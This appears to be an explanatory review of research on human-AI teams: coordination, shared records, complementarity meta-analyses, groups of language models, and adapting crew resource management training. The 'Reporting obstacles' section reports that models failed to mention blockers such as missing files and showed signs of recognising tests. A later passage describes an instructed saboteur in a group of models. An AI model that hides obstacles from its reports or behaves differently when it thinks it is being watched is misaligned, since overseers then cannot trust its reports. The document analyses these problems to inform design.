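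Players preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding, but the teams' scores did not differ reliably. With 29 players, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. The burger-making experiment with GPT-4o mini also suggested that how much people like a partner is a poor measure of how well it performs. Still, people who find a partner baffling will probably overrule it or stop using it when they can, and a fixed number of laboratory games does not show this.

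Language models learn many human conventions from human writing, so they shouldn't have the Overcooked problem in full. Yet in the tangram game, copies of GPT-5 came to understand each other far better than they understood people. Developers also train language models on tasks that software can score. If the score covers only the finished result, the model isn't rewarded for working in a way that a colleague can follow. Developers have to test an agent with people to find out whether it is a good partner, because neither its individual score nor its cooperation with copies of itself measures that.

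### When shared records go out of date

Partners in Overcooked respond to each other within seconds, but a language-model agent may write code overnight, working from files several people wrote over the previous month. Lindley and colleagues argue that such teams need coordination continuity, defined as the extent to which collaborators sustain a workable basis for interdependent action as the work progresses. They developed the idea from three cases. A written goal can stay in a file after its significance has changed, and an agent that reads the file may have no way to know this.

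One study followed four people in a small scientific team working with biological data from March to June 2026. The team kept slides, notes, definitions and specifications in a repository that both people and agents could use. It also used "question loops", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time and the team agreed on each answer before going ahead. One question drew three different answers from three members, revealing a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But much of the discussion took place around the screen and never reached the agent. When members passed on code that an agent had written, the next person could often see what it did but not why.

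Another study involved seven members of a machine-learning research team that planned its work in two-week sprints and rebuilt its common understanding at meetings. Between meetings, members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective when they differed subtly on the priorities or on what would count as success. Members said that agents widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood by increasing the amount of code and analysis.

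The researchers also studied their own working environment, a repository called the Assembly, from March to October 2026. Its agents first consulted the written goals and specifications, which often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings and in work with agents. The repository held 186 meeting transcripts but no records of people's exchanges with agents. It was hard to know which material an agent was using, or whether it still reflected what the team wanted.

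The same thing could happen in the camera analysis. If the team decides at a meeting to exclude night flights but nobody updates the goal file, the agent will follow the file and include them. The statistician will check the code against the same file and approve it. Both will have done their jobs correctly according to the file, but the analysis won't answer the question the team now has.

Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend that systems show the status of a record as well as its contents, such as whether a goal is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or superseded a plan, and whether an agent still suits its role. People may disagree about a record's status, so the system should show the disagreement rather than quietly settle it. Teams should also record the reasons for important decisions, but recording every exchange would make those reasons hard to find.

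Constant checking would be exhausting, so Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating it at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handing work to another person is one example. In the camera analysis, another comes just before the organisation orders new cameras. Asking then whether the analysis should still include night flights takes a minute and could change the decision.

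This theory is plausible but untested. Nobody has yet applied the framework in advance to see whether teams that follow it make fewer mistakes. The cases can't confirm it because they were used to develop it. Two of them are small, the third is the researchers' own workplace, and AI helped to analyse the material. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the findings may not transfer to other kinds of work, team sizes or agents.

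More direct evidence shows that extra written context does not automatically help an agent. Programmers often use a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to tell coding agents about a project, as agent developers recommend. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested different coding agents on two collections of programming tasks and found that the files did not significantly improve performance. The agents followed the instructions well, and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result. Lindley and colleagues note that the files also raised the cost of running the agents. However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of OpenAI's Codex agents that found gains in efficiency but did not control for how the agents received the files. The effect on cost may therefore depend on the agent and the set-up.

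These tests are weak evidence of how useful records are to a team. A benchmark task normally comes with a description and a way of checking the answer, so success rarely depends on what colleagues decided earlier. But agents were found to follow context files well, so they will presumably follow outdated instructions too. A short file that one person keeps current is probably safer than a long one that nobody maintains.

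### Reporting obstacles

Reporting failure is one of the clearest duties in the Basic Compact, and current models do not do it reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

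OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". An omission does the same damage to a colleague as deception, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead. Suppose the file of height readings is missing from the camera data, and the agent estimates heights from the flight plans. The statistician needs to know this to decide whether the estimates are good enough. If the agent doesn't report it, the report looks like a finished analysis, and the statistician has little reason to question the heights.

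The tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested. If the model reports obstacles more fully when it recognises a test, it will omit them more often in ordinary work than in tests. The test results do not show whether its reporting changes in this way.

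OpenAI reported that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging for designers because instructions are easy to change. But a company that uses the same models in another product may need to add and test its own. Some omissions also remain, and the statistician cannot tell from a report which obstacles it leaves out.

The statistician therefore needs some information that doesn't pass through the agent. The software that runs the agent can keep its own log of missing files, failed commands and deleted records. A full log would be too long to read, and most of its entries would concern problems the agent had solved. It would be more useful for the software to compare the log with the agent's report and show the statistician only the unresolved problems and deleted records that the report omits.

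## When does a human-AI team do better than its best member?

A team can communicate well and still do worse than its best member would alone. Suppose a navigator working alone finds the best route on 60 days out of 100, planning software alone finds it on 80, and the two together find it on 75. The team does better than the navigator alone, which researchers call human augmentation, but worse than the software alone. Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that the team does better than its best member, so here the two would need to find the best route on more than 80 days.

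### What human groups leave unsaid

A group has the best chance of beating its best member when its members know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the right choice becomes clear only when members pool facts that they hold separately. Suppose a drone crew has to choose between two launch sites, and every fact matters equally:

| Advantage | Who knows it |
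|---|---|
| North: firm ground | Everyone |
| North: close to the targets | Everyone |
| North: good radio reception | Everyone |
| South: easy road access | Everyone |
| South: sheltered from the afternoon wind | Navigator |
| South: no power lines nearby | Pilot |
| South: sun behind the camera | Photographer |

Each of the three members knows three advantages of the northern site and two of the southern one, so they all arrive preferring the northern site. Together they know four advantages of the southern site, which is the better choice.

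Discussion often fails to reveal this, partly because a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of the three members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. A fact known to only one person comes up with probability 0.4, and all three private facts come up in only 6 percent of discussions (0.4³). The crew also has little reason to keep looking, because everybody already agrees.

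According to Grote and Kozlowski, groups in such tasks share common information two standard deviations more than unique information. They are eight times less likely to make the right decision than groups whose members all have the full information. Across a wider range of studies, information sharing correlated with team performance at ρ = .42, and at .50 when members had to combine unique information. The comparison with fully informed groups is better evidence of causation than these correlations, because the experimenters decide who knows what.

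Even when people speak up, their teammates may not make good use of what they say. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, studied 29 all-human teams of five that solved a problem by chat. Members struggled to use what their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages, and gave too little weight to useful but ambiguous information.

### Following the expert

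Sometimes one member knows more than the others, and the group would do best to accept that person's answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on how well human groups do this. When a group doesn't know who its expert is, it usually beats its average member but not its best one. Once it knows, it reliably matches the expert's performance, at least on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer.

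Groups can do better still if a member who has the right answer can prove it to the others. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Laughlin and others in which groups beat the best individuals at working out which letters stood for which numbers. In a drone crew, the navigator can show on a chart that a route crosses closed airspace, but the photographer can't prove a hunch that the light is about to change. Like the photographer's crewmates, someone working with an AI system often has to decide whether to accept a judgment they can't check, from a partner that is the expert on some cases but not others.

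### The average result with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The same researchers' update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), shares almost no studies with the first analysis. AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the standardised difference *d* corrected for small samples.

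| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever partner was better alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured averages is partly due to chance. This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good. In the update, the loss shrinks to −0.20 when the outlying experiments are excluded, so its direction is more certain than its size.

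Most researchers who tested generative AI did not measure whether the person added anything. The update includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, and only 54 of its 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. It covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time it was published.

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Human-AI teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose.

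Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

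The people judging hotel reviews may have taken the AI's verdicts into account. Like the photographer who disagreed with an AI about 34 pictures, they could have chosen better than a coin toss and still done worse than if they had never overruled it. If their errors and the AI's were unrelated, they disagreed with the AI on about 48 of every 100 reviews and settled on the right verdict in about 29 of those, while the AI was right in 33.

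Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, which may be another, simpler reason. A person who stubbornly keeps to their own answer does a lot of harm if the AI is the better partner, but little otherwise.

The type of task also mattered in the 2024 meta-analysis. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). On creative tasks they did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results, the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may be easier to share because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision experiments, by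 contrast, both partners answered the whole question and the person then chose between the answers.

If that explanation is right, dividing a decision into parts should help too. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to tell whether it does. In the update, some division of labour was associated with better team performance, measured against the better partner alone (*p* = .031) and against people alone (*p* = .005). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in other ways. It is still the most useful lead for designers in either analysis.

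### Why different errors help

A weaker partner can improve a team's results if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, two people are each right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among the three is right about 83 percent of the time, better than the AI alone. If two copies of the AI replaced the people and made the same mistakes as the first, the vote would be right 80 percent of the time.

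The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different systematic errors, which tended to cancel out. Adding a single AI model to a group of people noticeably improved the diagnoses, as did adding people to a group of models.

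In this arrangement a rule combines the answers, so no doctor has to decide when to overrule the AI. A person who combines them can get the weights wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own. If a shadow on a scan misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist takes their agreement as confirmation, even though both judgments rest on the same shadow.

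### Experiments at work and online

Most workplace experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. The best known took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing an idea for a real business need, and expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

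| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | | 6% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 10% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also made specialists' proposals less one-sided, much as a colleague from another department normally would. Research and development staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

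Adding a second person to someone working with AI improved average quality by almost nothing. Pairs with AI produced more of the very best proposals than individuals with AI, which may matter more to a company that will develop only a few, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .061). Neither was the difference in average quality between pairs with and without AI. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the evaluators.

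People without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Every person or pair generated five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for pairs with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's tendency to agree with people may have weakened their judgment, or that people may have known ideas less well when AI had helped write them. The AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average, because they had better ideas to choose from.

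The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show complementarity. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text in their final proposals, so the AI may have produced much of the gain by itself. The data don't show whether the professionals improved on its first draft.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human and AI partners more directly. They paired each of 2,234 people recruited online with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report, and both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, but nearly 95 percent of people with an AI partner recognised it as an AI.

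People with an AI partner each produced 50 percent more ads than people with a human partner, or about 5.8 compared with 3.8, judging by the totals. A pair of people therefore made about 7.7 ads, more than a person and an AI did, but with twice the human labour. Ads from the human-AI pairs had better text and worse pictures, and they resembled one another more. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times, ads from the two kinds of pair did equally well in clicks, costs and reading time.

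The kind of conversation associated with good results also depended on whether the partner was a person or an AI. Human pairs whose messages focused more on rapport and feelings produced more ads, while those who focused more on the task produced fewer. In human-AI pairs, task-focused messages were associated with better text and pictures, and social messages with worse ones. People chose how to talk, so this doesn't prove that the type of message caused the results. But differences in diligence alone can't easily explain the pattern, because diligent people should do well with either kind of partner. The pattern gives designers reason to doubt that small talk from an AI would help the way small talk between colleagues seems to.

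Some people also get more from AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated the problem-solving ability of 667 people separately from their ability to work with an AI. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. According to an article from Northeastern University, some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and needed an explanation fit for a 12-year-old, and got more useful answers.

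GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but a gain over people working alone isn't complementarity. The finding about perspective-taking is more useful here because it concerns something the person contributes. Perspective-taking probably matters most with models that guess what a vague request means instead of asking.

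### New hidden profiles

When every member of a team has a private AI assistant, each learns things that the others never see. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, observed this among twelve researchers in three teams, who had 100 minutes to produce a paper using whichever AI tools they liked. All three teams found that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. In one team, a member brought back an AI-written summary full of unexplained acronyms, and the others struggled to follow it.

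Observers logged 33 uses of AI, and in 27 they saw no team decision to accept, change or reject the output. Teams may have made some of those decisions in private, and the observers may have missed others. The study also had no teams without AI, and the deadline alone could have caused much of the trouble. But the mechanism is the same as in the launch-site example. If the photographer's assistant finds that the southern site has no power lines and the photographer doesn't pass this on, the crew is no better informed.

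Putting the AI in the middle of the conversation does not always help. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and others with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, in which pairs talked through a problem and Microsoft's Copilot then drafted a document from the transcript. These documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. More people dropped out of some conditions than others, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a transcript contains only what the pair said, and people in hidden-profile tasks mostly say what everyone already knows.

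### Groups of language models

If an organisation replaces some of those people with AI agents, the agents also have to find and use one another's knowledge. Pappu and colleagues tested whether language models can do this by having four of them discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. They used three classic tasks from research on human groups. In one, Lost at Sea, the group ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht. One model received the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking, which made it the expert.

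The group's error was 56 percent larger than the expert's when the others didn't know which model was the expert, and 59 percent larger when they did. The researchers had optimised the instructions to encourage deference. Human groups in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was. But Pappu and colleagues did not run human groups, and for these tasks they used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that are now old.

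The conversations suggest why the groups did badly. In a similar task set on the Moon, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the spacesuits controlled temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another model called these points valid but proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise. Groups that compromised more fell further behind their expert in two of the three tasks, while groups whose members deferred more came closer. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test this.

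Compromise is reasonable when each member has different information. Another task was a hidden profile about candidates for student president. When each model held the hidden facts about one candidate, telling the group which model held which facts cut its excess error from 66 to 17 percent, and the remaining gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Knowing who knows what is half of what psychologists call transactive memory. This knowledge helped much less when one model held all the facts, because the others had nothing to add and should have deferred to it.

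Compromise also protected the groups against sabotage. When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to spoil the result, performance hardly suffered. If every member has equal weight, a saboteur and an expert each have a quarter of the influence in a group of four and an eighth in a group of eight. This fits the finding that larger groups fell further short of their expert. A group that defers to whoever claims expertise would make better use of real experts but would be easier to deceive.

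Stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took part in tests on standard machine-learning benchmarks. Different models do best on different problems there, so the researchers also calculated the score a group would get by always following the best model for each problem:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Group, expert not named | Group, expert named | Best model for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
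| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that groups fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member. Their abstract attributes the larger loss to groups that knew who the expert was, but the figures are for groups that did not know. Groups that knew fell 4 to 24 percent short and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

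The researchers named the best model separately for each problem, which nobody could do in ordinary use, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Without that help, groups never beat the best single model, though with 100 problems per benchmark, most of the differences are too small to mean much. The results suggest that these stronger models can make some use of being told which model is the expert, and that a system that learns which model to trust on each kind of problem would help more than another round of discussion.

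### When the AI is usually the best member

As AI systems improve, more tasks move into the group where adding a person has tended to worsen the result. The vote between an AI and two people shows why. If the people are still right 70 percent of the time, the vote beats the AI only until the AI is right about 84 percent of the time. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the vote is right only 89 percent of the time. Even when both people disagree with the AI, it is then right three and a half times as often as they are, so the best rule is to ignore their votes, although their errors are still unrelated to the AI's.

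People can still add information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI chooses the better of two launch sites on 95 days out of 100, and four of its five mistakes happen because its data are missing something, such as a locked gate. A crew member who has seen the gate can raise the number of correct choices to 99 by overruling the AI on those four days. If the same person also overrules it on a hunch on ten other days, at least nine of those changes will be mistakes, and the total will fall to 91 or lower. A useful rule for such a team is to overrule the AI only when someone has relevant information that it lacks.

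The AI also needs to know what people want. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, Virdi and Pu (2026) showed a picture of a web page to either a person or a language model and had them describe it in words to Claude Opus 4.8, which tried to recreate it. When Claude Opus 5 gave the instructions, the recreated page scored about 0.93 out of 1 for similarity, compared with 0.75 when people did. The people described the general arrangement almost as well, but were bad at specifying exact sizes and proportions.

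Only six people's sessions counted, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment also gave the model the target picture, which in real design work often exists only in someone's head. That person is still needed as the source of the goal, even if they describe it badly. The system's designer could help by letting the person draw or drag the boxes instead of describing them.

How much people can add to the team can change. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn. The hotel and bird experiments suggest one reason to agree, if people who know a task better are also better at spotting the AI's mistakes. A photographer who always accepts the AI's choice of picture gets little practice at choosing, and may become less able to notice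 when the AI is wrong.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what a scientific team of people and AI should settle in advance, including who has shown greater competence at each task, who holds information the other lacks, when the two should judge independently before talking, and when to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Human groups often leave these questions until they come up in conversation. A mixed team has more reason to settle them early, because a person can easily mistake the AI's fluency for competence and the answers may change with the next model.

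Law, ethics or safety may require a person to make the decision, even where the AI alone would be more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases it is sensible to measure the team's improvement over the unaided person. An organisation that is free to choose who decides should record both the AI's first answer and the team's final one, and check them once the correct answer is known. It can then see which kinds of human correction improved the result, and stop asking for those that didn't.

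## Do the methods used to train human crews work for teams with AI members?

People have to speak up to correct a colleague, whether human or AI, and airlines have trained crews to do so for more than forty years. Their method, crew resource management (CRM), covers skills other than handling the aircraft, such as communication, leadership and decision-making. As Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) describe in *Whither CRM?*, hospitals, armed forces and the shipping industry have since adopted it.

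### Warnings that captains missed

When United Airlines Flight 173 began circling near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978, it had about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for an hour at about 220 pounds a minute. The captain was busy with a landing-gear fault. After 38 minutes he asked for figures based on flying for another fifteen minutes, and the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here". At the average rate, the aircraft had about 23 minutes of fuel left, and 23 minutes later all four engines had failed. Ten of the 189 people on board died in the crash.

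According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, nobody else in the crew warned about fuel. The engineer's remark was true but easy to miss. "We have 23 minutes of fuel and need to start the approach now" would have been much harder to ignore. Investigators concluded that the two junior officers either had not grasped how serious the situation was or had not got it across. The captain also had far more flying experience, which may have made them less willing to question him. The warnings were clearer in the Tenerife runway collision a year earlier. According to Professional Pilot, the KLM captain dismissed his flight engineer, who had warned him twice that another aircraft was still on the runway.

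NASA held a workshop on such crashes in 1979, and United began the first comprehensive American training programme in 1981. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) recount in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that early courses borrowed heavily from management seminars. These courses tried to make juniors more assertive and captains less authoritarian, partly through games such as ranking supplies for survival on the Moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses dealt more with flying, used simulators, and taught specific habits for preventing and catching errors.

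Four of these habits matter most for mixed teams. Speaking up means saying what is wrong, why it matters and what to do about it. Cross-checking means comparing a colleague's action with an independent source, as when the navigator reads the drone's height from an instrument instead of asking the pilot. In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it back and the sender confirms it. In a briefing, the crew agrees beforehand on the plan, who does what, and what would make them change the plan.

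### What the trials found

The evidence that training improves teamwork is stronger than most of the evidence about shared mental models or trust, because experimenters can train some teams and not others. *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008) pooled 93 results from 2,650 teams. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) included only studies with an untrained comparison group. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies of post-task reviews, covering 915 teams.

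| Method | Effect on teamwork | Effect on performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team training | ρ = .44 | ρ = .39 | *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?*, quoted by Grote and Kozlowski |
| Teamwork training, controlled studies | *d* = 0.68 | *d* = 0.92 | McEwan and colleagues |
| The same, without outliers | *d* = 0.55 | *d* = 0.58 | McEwan and colleagues |
| After-action reviews | *d* = 0.79 for all outcomes together | | Keiser and Arthur |

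The correlations here compare trained with untrained teams. If half the teams received training, a ρ of .39 would correspond to a *d* of about 0.85. The figures without outliers are safer to rely on and still substantial. A *d* of 0.58 puts the average trained team ahead of about 72 percent of untrained ones. Outside observers also saw a larger improvement in teamwork (0.80) than team members reported (0.38), so the effect isn't just trained people rating themselves higher.

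Teamwork training seems to work better when it includes practice. Simulations had an effect of 0.78 on teamwork and team reviews had an effect of 0.64, while the effect of lectures was 0.19 and not statistically significant. But the differences between methods could be due to chance (*p* = .10), and lectures did improve performance. Most of the teams in the performance studies were newly formed, and more than half of the results came from laboratory experiments.

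Whether CRM has made flying safer is much less certain. Helmreich and colleagues rule out accident rates as a test of CRM because serious accidents are so rare. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per two million flights would have one every four years. If training halved that risk, decades might pass before anyone could tell the improvement from luck. Grote and Kozlowski note that fatal accidents in the United States have fallen since the government required the training, but aircraft and navigation equipment improved over the same period. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation and other industries. Trainees liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety could not be determined. Twenty years later, Pollitt and colleagues found that few evaluations had been done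 since.

The benefits may also fade. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over several years, even with refresher courses. Pollitt and colleagues write that critics in the industry see many courses as a "checkbox" exercise of lectures and online modules. An organisation that adapts CRM for its AI users as an annual slide presentation would be adopting the part with the weakest evidence.

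### Two halves of every exercise

The human trials trained the people on both sides of each exchange. If software replaces the pilot, training can reach only the navigator and the photographer, and designers have to build the other half:

| Method | What people can practise | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Planning around the software's weak points | A description of its limits that stays current after updates |
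| Closed-loop communication | Checking the value that comes back | A read-back of the value it will act on |
| Cross-training | Learning what the other job requires | A way of turning a demonstration into changed behaviour |
| Practice with failures | Noticing plausible false messages | A simulator that reproduces its real errors |
| Debrief | Agreeing on what to change | A log, and a place to store the lesson |
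| Speaking up | Challenging with a reason | A response that depends on whether the reason is good |

Mixed teams have direct trial evidence for some of these methods and little more than a reasonable argument for others.

### Briefings and read-backs

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways of introducing people to a machine partner. Sixty people each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another controlled by a rule-based program. Each pair had to identify targets and then, at some risk, identify the weapons that hostile targets carried. One group first read a six-page description of the program, another flew a practice round with it, and a third learned only how to give it commands.

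Reading a description of the program and practising with it both helped people form sophisticated strategies sooner. The most useful facts were how the program chose its targets and that its aircraft could withstand more damage, so it should take the dangerous work. Most people found the formulas behind its decisions too complicated to use. Those who had read the description adopted good strategies fastest, but they also became cautious, which kept their scores down. Those who had practised took more risks and experimented more, but felt they understood the program less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration. The program followed fixed rules, so a six-page description could be accurate. A description of a language model would be less complete and would need checking after every update.

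Even people who learn closed-loop communication use it sparingly. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* found that closed-loop communication made up a small share of what trauma teams said, and a smaller share with real patients than in simulations. Most confirmations were "yes" or "OK", with no read-back.

Software can easily repeat every message, but a read-back is more useful when it shows the setting stored in the flight controls. Suppose the navigator writes "limit 150 over the town", meaning that the drone must stay above 150 metres, and the software stores 150 as a maximum. The reply "Understood, limit 150 over the town" would repeat the ambiguity, while a display that reads "maximum height 150 m, waypoints 6 to 8" would let the navigator see the mistake. Navigators still need to practise checking the display.

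### Swapping jobs with a robot

Cross-training teaches team members one another's jobs, often by having them swap. In two experiments from 1996 and 1998 that McEwan and colleagues include, it improved performance by 0.88 and 0.46 standard deviations. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* pooled studies of cross-training, coordination training and guided self-correction, and found a small-to-moderate overall effect.

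Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted cross-training for a person and a robot and tested it with 36 people. The partners first worked in their own roles, then swapped. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that the robot used both phases to learn a model of each person. By doing the robot's job, people could show it how they wanted the job done.

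Teams that had swapped roles in training performed better than teams whose robot had learned by standard reinforcement learning, and the people trusted their robot more. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) reports the same advantages and suggests monitoring whether the robot's model of the person stabilizes, to detect human errors during training.

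This is the clearest case of a training method for human teams also working with a machine, but it may work for a different reason than it does with people. The experiment compared two ways of teaching a robot, so it doesn't show how much the people learned from swapping jobs. A language-model agent that swapped jobs with the navigator would have a transcript of the session, but it wouldn't carry the lesson into the next flight unless someone stored it or retrained the model.

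Training the human in the AI's job could still be worthwhile. A navigator who flies the drone for an afternoon learns when a pilot needs the next height limit, and a software pilot needs it at about the same time. But the navigator will also learn which parts of the job are hard for people, and these may not be the parts that are hard for the software. The software may easily handle gusts that trouble a human pilot, yet misunderstand an abbreviation that would be clear to any person.

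### Practising with failures

Crews that rehearse predictable emergencies mostly learn to follow the procedure. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which varied, less predictable practice prepared people better for unexpected events. Entin and Serfaty trained teams to adapt to stress, and McEwan and colleagues calculated that this training raised performance by 0.93 standard deviations. The study was small, though, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.72.

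In the drone laboratory's experiment, where a hidden experimenter acted as the pilot, crews got better at overcoming faulty displays but worse at overcoming the pilot's errors. Every crew experienced failures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of ordinary practice. Even so, experiencing a teammate's errors may not be enough to teach people to catch them. After each exercise, a trainer should at least tell the crew which message was false and how they could have known.

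Trainers also need to consider how often the software fails in training. If it gives a false height at one target in 500 in real use but at one in five during training, the crew may start work distrusting everything it sends. Trainers could mix exercises that include failures with long uneventful flights, which would also let people practise staying alert when nothing goes wrong.

### Reviewing the work together

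After-action reviews have some of the best average results of any team intervention, but their effects vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83, slightly more than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in six was zero or negative, though some of the variation is due to chance.

In debriefs, technology has so far mostly helped teams perform the task under review. Keiser examined 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology supported performance of the task, as a simulator does, in 92 percent of the reviews. *Socratic* (2025) uses AI to coach human teams, so the AI is not a member whose own work is under review. The closest experience with machine members comes from BugWright2, a European project on inspection with several robots. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"*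 (2023) describes the project's briefings and debriefings as very effective at bringing out people's different expectations of each robot and partly realigning them. The researchers did not compare these results with those of teams that skipped the debriefings.

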